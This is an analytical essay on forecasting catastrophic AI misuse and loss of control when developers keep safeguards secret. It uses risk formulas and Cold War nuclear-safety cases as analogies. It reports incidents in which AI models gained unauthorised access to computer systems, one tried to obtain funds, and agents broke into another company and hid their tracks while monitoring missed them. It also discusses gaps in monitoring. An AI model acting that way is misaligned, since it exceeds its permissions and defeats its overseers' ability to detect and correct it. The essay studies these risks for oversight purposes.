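# Forecasting AI catastrophes when the safeguards are secret or poorly understood

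## What is being forecast and what is hidden

Forecasting AI catastrophes means estimating how likely it is that people will use an AI model to do mass harm, or that an AI system will escape the control of those who run it. Older industries routinely use such estimates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites that rule to show what quantified risk makes possible. It also points out that the companies that train the most capable models set thresholds in their safety frameworks for what a model can do, but not for the risk itself. Much of the estimating therefore falls to outside forecasters, who have no access to those companies' confidential information.

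Suppose two forecasters read the same test results and agree on how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. One puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 5,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 50. Their estimates differ because they assumed different safeguards, meaning the technical and human measures that are supposed to stop a dangerous action or limit its harm. Developers keep much of the detail about their safeguards secret.

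Models with the same abilities can pose different risks. Anthropic, for example, released a single underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. A forecast based on ability alone would assign both the same risk.

### Events that a forecast can be scored on

Catastrophic misuse is mass harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI model. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot promptly stop. The meaning of misuse is fairly settled, but loss of control has many rival definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed them and found no consensus. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves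 room for recovery. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it would cover even a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions.

A forecast of loss of control can move from near zero to near certainty depending on how the term is defined. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Loss of control has arguably already happened under the Senate bill's definition, but it has not under the International AI Safety Report's. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that operators can contain fairly easily, "bounded"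 loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" covers permanent outcomes such as human extinction. The grades help sort scenarios, but their boundaries are deliberately inexact, so a forecaster still has to specify a threshold.

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory thresholds such as California's to other documents. The risk of that kind of event could be rated "very low" even if there were a substantial chance of an attack that kills a thousand people.

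Take a question of the sort that surveys and panel discussions often pose: "Will AI cause a catastrophe in the next few years?" Nobody could settle a bet on it. Here is an invented replacement:

> Before 1 January 2029, will an attack anywhere in the world kill at least 1,000 people within twelve months, where the attackers deliberately used a general-purpose AI model and a published official investigation concludes that the attack would probably have failed, or killed fewer than 1,000, without the model?

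This version has a stated event, a harm threshold, a deadline and a causal role for the AI. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) has a similar template, which also fixes the geographic scope. The causal role is the easiest part to leave out, and its absence probably does the most damage, because within a few years almost any attacker will have used an AI model for something. A question about loss of control also needs to specify how long the system must go on acting after its operators first try to stop it.

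### Four kinds of safeguard, and how much of each is public

Anthropic and OpenAI provide most of the public detail used here. Anthropic discloses more about its own failures than OpenAI does, so outsiders can reasonably expect to be missing at least what Anthropic withholds.

Access controls limit who or what can use a model, its tools or its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's February report describes classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block those that would help with chemical or biological weapons. It also lists exemptions. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000, a few hundred other users have them, and a government version with no classifier requirement is available to as many security-cleared users as Anthropic can serve. Anthropic redacted part of its account of how it vets exempt users. The report also names ten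 security controls for the weights and states that they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. This is unusually frank, but an outsider still cannot work out from a list of controls how likely they are to fail.

Monitoring means watching what a model does and reacting. Anthropic has published figures on this. For more than 90% of its employees, a supervising model checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produces. In a pilot test on 187 artificial cases of subtle sabotage, the supervisor caught 91%. In regular use, the supervisor raises about 10,000 alarms a week, a second model filters them, and a researcher reads around 20 transcripts. The pilot test left out the filter, and Anthropic states that it "did not evaluate" how good its follow-up investigations are at catching a misaligned model, one that pursues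 aims its developer did not intend. Because the test covered only the first step, the 9% of cases it missed is not the failure probability, the chance that a safeguard does not stop an event it was meant to stop. One whole appendix of the report is blacked out for reasons of public safety.

A deployment gate is a decision that a model must pass before the developer uses it internally or releases it. Developers usually publish the rule but not the documents behind each decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model that reaches "High" capability may not be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the requirement starts during development. The evidence for each decision goes into an internal Safeguards Report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the report's required contents: the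 ways severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work against each, and the risk that remains. An outside forecaster would want the same information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet the European code, is likewise a summary of a fuller text.

Veto points are the people or bodies with authority to stop a training run, a deployment or an action. Titles can mislead about who has this authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, but according to OpenAI it then "makes recommendations" to the company's leadership, so the leadership holds the veto. Outsiders do sometimes learn that a company has stopped a run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage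 of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its framework. Outsiders rarely learn the arguments behind such decisions. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk that same month, the public learned that senior staff had argued both ways only because Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the draft and then published the review.

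Developers have defensible reasons for some of this secrecy. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it redacted text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Some outside reviewers see the full text. Forecasters who don't see it cannot tell which reason explains a given redaction, and the two reasons have quite different implications for risk.

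### Models the public cannot use

All of this is harder for internal models, which developers use themselves but don't offer to the public. Once a model is released, outsiders can attack its safeguards and publish what they find, so its failure probability is at least partly observable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that, by default, internal deployments get neither outside testing before release nor public scrutiny afterwards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have made exceptions by each giving the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But developers write system cards, their most detailed safety documents, when they release a model, so a model that is never released may not get one.

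According to Charnock and colleagues, these models do AI research, generate training data and maintain the developer's own infrastructure. A fault in any of this work can carry over into later models. Outsiders also cannot assume that the models run with the public product's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the July 2026 incidents were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes".

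What is hidden can also change quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that none of its internal models had capabilities beyond those of its best public model. By mid-July it had an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 had not gone through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. A forecaster still relying on the February report in July would have been wrong about Anthropic's most capable model.

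### A formula for the risk

The standard way to combine these pieces is to multiply them. In words, the annual risk is roughly the number of dangerous events in a year, times the chance that every safeguard fails to stop one, times the chance that a catastrophe then follows. In symbols:

**R ≈ λ × p × c**

Here λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of dangerous events, p is the chance that all the safeguards fail, and c is the chance of catastrophe if they do. A dangerous event is an attempt or a malfunction that could end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Murray and colleagues use nearly the same structure, but their last term is the size of the harm. A forecast question already sets a harm threshold, so the forecaster needs only the chance of crossing it.

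The two forecasters from the beginning can now be called the optimist and the pessimist. Every number in this table is invented.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events per year (λ) | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that all safeguards fail (p) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe after that (c) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Annual risk (R) | 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 | 0.02, or 1 in 50 |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree only about p, and ordinary beliefs can produce that disagreement even if both have read the same test reports. Suppose there are three safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand, which is the optimist's figure. If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, all three fail together one time in ten, which is the pessimist's figure.

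The formula is an approximation that works when R is small. If dangerous events arrive independently at a steady rate, the exact probability over t years is 1 − e^(−λpct), which gives the pessimist about 18% over a decade instead of the 20% from simple multiplication. A more common error is to multiply a rate based on one definition of a dangerous event by a probability based on another, which gives a meaningless product. Counting every attempt to get round a classifier gives an enormous λ and a tiny c, because most people who try are curious or bored. Counting only determined attackers gives a small λ and a large c. Either definition can work if it is used throughout.

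The failure probability p is an average over every route to the model. Suppose 99% of dangerous events meet the optimist's full set of safeguards and 1% come by a route where none is switched on. The average failure probability then rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, which makes the risk about eleven times as high. An outsider could study the well-guarded route in great detail without detecting this increase.

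Anthropic now breaks down risk in a similar way. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's August 2026 report as factoring each misalignment risk into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only "if you could measure these things". The same applies to the formula above, which shows where people disagree but cannot supply the inputs.

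### Withheld, unmeasured and not yet measurable

The inputs can be missing for three different reasons, and only one of them is secrecy.

The developer knows some facts but withholds them, and sufficiently detailed disclosure would remove this kind of ignorance. Anthropic's August report redacts one incident in full. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the Claude model that reviewed the draft judged that incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, lists questions about the July incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, including how one of its models tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

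The developer could find out other facts but has not. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic issued its February report during this period without having considered the platforms as a source of risk, so publishing the report unredacted would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic learned more by having a model read every message people had sent there in those months. After it excluded its own teams and deliberate testing, 62 high-risk transcripts remained, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them. Anthropic has since revised its February rating from "very low" to "low", and it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

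There are also facts that nobody can yet measure. In one trial, people given two days and a Claude model with its safeguards removed wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Their plans scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet, though every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to infer from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work. It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tests have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. This problem affects the term c most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes historical data on rare, severe harms as sparse or absent, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI even the list of relevant events cannot be completed.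 Disclosure rules do not help here, because the developer does not have the number either.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is withholding information or does not have it. For example, one unanswered question in the Casar letter is whether Anthropic can affirm that its three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic may know and prefer not to say, in which case pressure might produce an answer. It may not have looked everywhere, in which case it would have to search first. Or the old records may not contain enough information to answer the question, even if Anthropic is willing to.

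## Safeguards on paper and safeguards in force

When a developer announces a safeguard, outsiders usually learn what it should do. To get from there to a failure probability, a forecaster has to ask four questions:

- Does the safeguard exist, or is it still a plan?
- Is it switched on?
- Does it cover this case?
- Does it work under the conditions of a real accident or attack?

A single "no" makes the announcement worthless for the event in question.

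Forecasters can rarely answer all four questions about an AI developer. They can often answer them about US nuclear weapons in the Cold War, because the government has since declassified many of the records. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might try to get around its safeguards. But the records let a reader compare official assurances with what engineers were writing in the same years.

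### The assurances of 1958

Early US atomic bombs had a visible safeguard. Crews kept the fissile material, which makes a nuclear explosion possible, apart from the high explosives until they armed the weapon. In the late 1950s the military began introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, which contained both from the start and were therefore ready for immediate use.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects official assurances about the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that this risk was a "negligible factor", because the weapons had various safety controls and could not detonate unless four separate control mechanisms operated. Some months later an officer briefing President Eisenhower called the probability "extremely remote" for a weapon "with proper safety controls", adding that "in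 fact, it approaches zero".

The officer's statement applied only to weapons with proper controls. Even if he was right, Eisenhower would still not have known how many weapons had those controls, or whether the controls would keep working in a plane crash. AI developers' test results are conditional in the same way, because they describe a safeguard that somebody has switched on and applied to the right traffic.

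Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Nathan Twining, had already spoken optimistically about weapons safety to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Neither knew that a new design, the sealed-pit weapon, was entering the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that their assurances did not cover these weapons, whose high explosives could go off in a crash and scatter plutonium.

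The engineers were less confident. In 1959 Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' arming and safety systems, produced a study that the Archive attributes to a young physicist, Carl Carlson. Carlson called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", since weapons that had to be ready for war could not also be perfectly safe. He put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million. That figure leaves out human error, which worried him a good deal, as did sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions". A forecaster who had only that figure would have had an estimate for one route to disaster and none for the others. Even the people who designed the safeguards did not fully know how well they were working in the field, because Carlson had trouble getting accident data out of the armed services. He recommended a channel for reporting every accident to the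 Atomic Energy Commission.

### Two bombs over Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight men on board died. The aircraft was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in flight. Its two sealed-pit Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, of about four megatons each, fell from the aircraft.

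Sandia's representative at the scene recorded what had happened to the parts of each bomb. The table is based on Bickelman (1961), *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*.

| | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact, after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
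| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Dial at "arm", but the contacts had apparently never closed |

Safety pins should have held the arming rods in place until a crew member pulled a cord from the cockpit, but the aircraft pulled the cords as it broke apart. Bomb 1 then went through almost the same sequence as in a deliberate attack. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) transcribes an internal film in which a Sandia engineer explains, "When it hit the ground, it tried to fire". The arm/safe switch stopped the bomb from firing because it needed a 28-volt signal to move to "arm" and never received one.

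Bomb 2 was further from exploding because it hit the ground before its timer had finished. Its switch was still worrying, because the impact had turned the dial to "arm" while also wrecking the contacts. A crash could evidently move the mechanism that had saved Bomb 1.

Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident and reached a very different conclusion. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) quotes his memo as saying that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives the bombs about six times their real yield, but it reports how Jones counted the safeguards. The Mark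 39 had four mechanisms against accidental detonation. Two were "not effective in the air" and a third failed during the fall, leaving only the switch. Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

Bickelman and Jones agree that the switch on Bomb 1 prevented the explosion, but they judge the safeguards by different standards. Bickelman compared each part with its specification, so a switch that was left at "safe" and stayed there passed. Jones considered whether the safeguards as a whole were adequate for a bomb carried on bombers that sometimes crash. For a forecaster, Jones's standard is the right one. "It worked as designed" is especially ambiguous when said of a bomb, because its designers also want it to explode. Hancock (2021), in *Brush with Catastrophe*, a US National Archives account, writes that Bomb 1 performed in accordance with its design, referring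 to the parachute and the trigger.

The Joint Chiefs had also counted four mechanisms in 1958, though perhaps not the same four. Either way, the count is a poor guide to the risk of a detonation in a crash. If each of four safeguards fails one time in a hundred (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. But in a mid-air break-up, two of them do not apply and the accident itself defeats a third. Only the fourth is left, so the chance of a detonation is one in a hundred, a million times higher, even though the fourth is no less reliable than before.

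According to the Sandia film, crews or faults had operated switches of the same type as the switch that was left by mistake in some thirty other incidents. That count is alarming, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many switches were in service and for how many years. Jones thought it credible that an aircraft breaking up could short-circuit the wire that carried the arming signal. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told a meeting in January 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion.

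A better safeguard already existed. In a second Sandia report from February 1961, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland found that the cords could not be trusted in an accident and urged the rapid completion of Alt 197, a modification that would remove them. The programme was under way before the crash, so an official could truthfully have told Congress on 23 January that the Air Force was fixing the problem. But Alt 197 is not among the modifications that Bickelman lists for the two bombs.

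The fix was imperfect. Some weeks later another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs that had the new switch. In one of them, a battery that the switch should have kept off came on, and investigators suspected that a short circuit had bypassed the switch.

### A standard that nobody could check

Two more B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The government then adopted a standard that the annual risk of an accidental detonation, in ordinary handling or in an accident, should not exceed one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. For ten thousand weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year.

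Setting this target did not show whether the weapons met it. In the mid-1970s a formal review of the stockpile found that analysts could not predict the probability of a nuclear detonation in certain "abnormal environments" (conditions such as fire and crushing). According to the National Security Archive, they could not even show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Secrecy was not the obstacle, since these analysts had the blueprints and the clearances and could set fire to the components. The 1958 claim of a probability approaching zero therefore cannot have rested on a sound analysis of fires and crashes, since nobody could do one fifteen years later.

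The engineers knew enough to be worried. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, signed a letter arguing that seven air-delivered weapon systems had safety problems serious enough to require retiring or refitting them. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, who recalled that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia staff began bringing a display board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings, which infuriated some defence officials. Senior officials settled on further studies and gradual replacement, partly because there had been no accidental detonation so far.

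The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. It made no firm decision on one of the disputed weapons, a missile that bombers carried on alert, until 1990, after a senator had taken an interest and the Washington Post had exposed the issue. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, permanently banned loading that missile on alert bombers in peacetime. Stevens believed that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

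### The Minuteman locks

At Goldsboro the last safeguard was in the right position. The dispute over the Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile that the United States first deployed in 1962, is about a safeguard that was installed in every launch centre but may not have stopped anyone.

Two-person crews controlled the missiles from underground. Before turning their keys, a crew had to "enable" the missiles, or unlock them so that they would accept a launch command. Such a lock can prevent an unauthorised launch if the crew must get the code from higher command.

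McNamara believed that the government was taking the danger of an unintended launch seriously. According to notes of the January 1963 meeting, which Wellerstein quotes, he explained that the United States was spending millions of dollars to minimize the chance of an accidental missile launch, though it could not be completely sure of having prevented one. He doubted that the Soviet Union was spending as much. Spending is decent evidence that a safeguard exists, but very poor evidence of how crews leave the switches set.

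Blair (2015), a former launch officer and then a Princeton researcher, maintained that until 1977 the enabling code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. His best evidence is the military's own documents. The Minuteman technical manual in force in June 1973 has the code switches set to eight zeros "under normal conditions", with a picture of the panel. The launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 checklist is the first with a step for inserting a code, which comes before turning the switch.

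Blair also quotes the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. That year the command set out to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install new panels that needed a code from outside. The stated purpose was to end each centre's "independent launch capability". The command needed this technical barrier because it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, which meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years and the Air Force had tolerated it. If so, the two-person rule that might have compensated for the open lock was only partly in force.

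The Air Force denied Blair's claim, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. Blair quotes the same sentence with "enable or launch" in place of "enable".

In either version, the denial rules out less than it seems to. No crew has ever had to unlock a Minuteman for war, so if "used" is read narrowly, the sentence could be true even if every panel in the country had been set to zeros. It also doesn't imply that the panels had any other setting, or that crews before 1977 lacked the code. Blair reports that, according to the same document, the procedure in the 1970s and later decades was for crews to receive a code from outside. This is right for the end of the 1970s, but the command's own history contradicts it for the years before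 1977.

Blair claims only that the panel had to show zeros before the missiles would respond to the keys, and that the crews knew this. He does not claim that eight zeros could launch a missile, though the story is usually told that way. His documents are stronger for the 1970s than for the 1960s. For the earlier years, he relies on the absence of any unlock code from the series of manuals going back to 1962, and on what he and other crew members remembered.

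The evidence favours Blair, though, on the question that matters for a forecast, and the exact digits hardly affect it. The command had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, so until then the people it was meant to restrain had it with them. Nextgov summarises Blair's explanation, from a 2004 essay, that the Air Force cared more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unintended launch, and so violated the spirit of a 1962 directive from President Kennedy. The documents are much weaker evidence of this motive than of the code's presence in the launch centres.

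### Safeguards missing inside AI developers

On 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, gave a briefing in Washington, largely about safeguards on internal models (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2 October 2026). Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan said that running models with protections against hacking turned off was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents. Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent the settings where they use the model.

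These were informed statements, but they were not measurements. Chan did not name an incident in which missing safeguards played a part, and the remarks Gioino quotes include no count of models or safeguards. The two had just published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder among the co-authors. That paper is about a future risk, so the prominence of its co-authors is not evidence for what Chan said about present safeguards.

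The companies' own admissions are better evidence, at least for tests. OpenAI has said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test from which its agents broke into another company, and Anthropic has said much the same of its July incidents. Both statements came before the briefing, so neither is a reply to Chan. The companies have a sensible reason for testing this way, because evaluators have to stop a model from refusing if they want to find out the worst it could do. But the test environment then has to contain the model without the safeguards that protect the public product. Somewhat like Jones, who counted four mechanisms and found one, the company has fewer safeguards in force during the test than it has on paper.

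In a survey answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said that its rule on safeguards during development for "Critical" models applies whether or not it ever releases the model, and that it also covers models it forecasts will become "Critical". But the rule depends on OpenAI giving the model that rating in time. In July 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that some experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment in advance. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

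A safeguard can also be running but not cover every use of a model. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers ran on its public products during the year when contractors were using its models without them. A safeguard that does cover a use can still fail when it is needed. OpenAI's report on its break-in showed that its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. Manning said that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators later used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Outside testers have since found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents, and the developer has extended that monitoring.

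### How large a discount

An outsider's discount has two parts. Let q be the chance that the safeguard is not in force for the event in question, because it does not exist, is switched off or does not cover the case. Let f be the chance that it fails in real conditions even though it is in force. If a safeguard that is not in force stops nothing, the failure probability is

**p = q + (1 − q) × f**

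In an invented example, a developer's tests show a failure rate of one in a thousand. An outsider thinks a determined attacker would succeed ten times as often as the testers, so f is 0.01, and puts q, the chance that the safeguard is not in force, at 5%. The overall failure probability, p, is then about 6%, sixty times the developer's figure. If the developer makes the safeguard ten times stronger, p falls only to about 5.1%. If it instead convinces the outsider that q is 0.5%, p falls to about 1.5%.

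The probability p that a safeguard fails can never be lower than the probability q that it is off, however good the test results are. A forecaster who cannot rule out a one in twenty chance that a safeguard is off should not use a failure probability below one in twenty, even if the tests alone would suggest a figure like one in a hundred million.

The right value of q depends on who can check the safeguards. For a public product that thousands of strangers attack every day, q can be small. For an internal model, a forecaster should give no credit for the public product's safeguards until the developer states which of them run on which internal uses. Specific statements deserve some credit, such as Anthropic's disclosure that a supervising model checks a share of its coding agent's commands, although that disclosure leaves f very uncertain. For capability tests, a forecaster should start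 by assuming that the model's own safeguards are off, because two developers have said that they turned them off.

The cases in this section can't be used to estimate q more precisely. People know about them because something went wrong or somebody talked. The Goldsboro crash left wreckage in a field, and Jones's memo was released through a freedom of information request more than four decades later. Blair knew about the code panels because he had worked with them. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, itself disclosed the break-in. Safeguards that were on and worked don't get this kind of attention, so a failure rate calculated from these cases would be too high.

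There is also an error in the other direction, because a lapse that does no harm can easily stay secret for good. The Minuteman panels may have been set to zeros for fifteen years without causing an accident. Correcting for both errors would require a full list of the safeguards that governments and developers have announced, with a record of which ones were in force on a given day, but no such list exists. The 5% above is a judgement, and these cases do not rule out 2% or 20%.

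## Who can stop an action, and whether they would

Some safeguards are people. An executive, a board or a duty engineer should notice that something is wrong and say stop, and developers' safety frameworks rely heavily on them. Such a veto works only if it meets three conditions:

- Authority: when this person says stop, others have to stop.
- Timely information: the person learns of the danger while stopping can still help.
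- Willingness: the person accepts the cost of stopping, which may be lost revenue, a rival's lead or their own job.

A published organisation chart shows only who has the authority to stop an action. Suppose an outsider is 95% sure that a safety committee can block a release, gives it a 60% chance of hearing about a serious problem in time, and thinks it would then act half the time. With these invented figures, the chance that the committee would stop the release is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%. A chart that removed all doubt about the committee's authority would raise that to 30%.

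Willingness depends partly on the evidence. Somebody who weighs costs against benefits will stop an action when

**P × H > C**

where P is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. A lot turns on whose harm goes into H. Imagine that a delay would cost a company $1 billion, and that a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion before it went bankrupt. The public would want the company to stop at any risk above 0.1%. Its shareholders would lose by stopping unless the risk was above 5%. An executive who served only the shareholders could have full authority and perfect information and still let a 2% risk through.

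### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the nuclear version of this problem, the "always/never" dilemma, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want weapons that always work on their order and never go off without it, but measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew whose headquarters has just been destroyed. The Air Force favoured "always" by keeping the Minuteman codes in the launch centres until 1977.

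The Air Force's terms for the two aims are "positive control" and "nuclear surety". Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public affairs article, explains how today's Minuteman crews serve both. The two members of a crew must turn their keys and switches together to send one "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews, so no crew can launch alone. But several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. If every crew in a missile field were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio. The programme that screens personnel for reliability weeds out both people who might launch without orders and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

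These rules make a crew's refusal nearly useless. Suppose there are five crews, each with a one in ten chance of refusing an order (both figures are invented). A launch takes two votes, so it fails only if at least four crews refuse. If the crews decide independently, that happens about once in 2,200 orders. The two-person rule therefore protects against launches that nobody ordered, but would rarely stop one ordered by the president.

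The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the secretary of defense nor Congress has to agree. Officers check that the order really comes from the president, and they have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal one.

The best-known refusals in nuclear history were unplanned. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped small charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade who happened to be on this boat, helped calm him down. Orlov is the main source, and in his written account the captain consults Arkhipov and the political officer and then decides to surface. Historians therefore have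 good reason to doubt the popular version, in which two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Accounts differ on whether the crew could have fired without permission from Moscow.

Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a shift at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellites signalled one American missile launch and then several more. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. His report gave valuable information to the people who had authority over a launch, but he had no power to order or forbid one himself. Analysts of the Soviet system doubt that its leaders would have launched missiles because of a satellite warning alone, without confirmation from radar.

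A forecaster can lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe to allow for the chance that somebody refuses to act. The reduction should be modest, because refusal depends on who is on duty and nobody has a list of the occasions when an officer had doubts and went along anyway.

### Who decides at the developers

The table covers decisions about releasing a model. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, so its row describes the April 2025 version. The Anthropic row draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, and the Google DeepMind row draws on the company's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

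| | Who decides | Who else has a say | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board may reverse the decision | Who sits on the advisory group, and how soon the board would hear of a dispute |
| Anthropic | Management, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing compliance | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports | Whether the company would pause if it could not keep its own commitments |
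| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, after reviewing a safety case | Not specified | Who sits on that body, and whether Google's leadership can overrule it |

OpenAI is unusually clear that its leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the framework does not name the members. The group has the final say only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This matters most for internal models, because the framework covers an agent that OpenAI uses only internally if it is a substantial advance in capability, and what counts as substantial is a matter of judgment.

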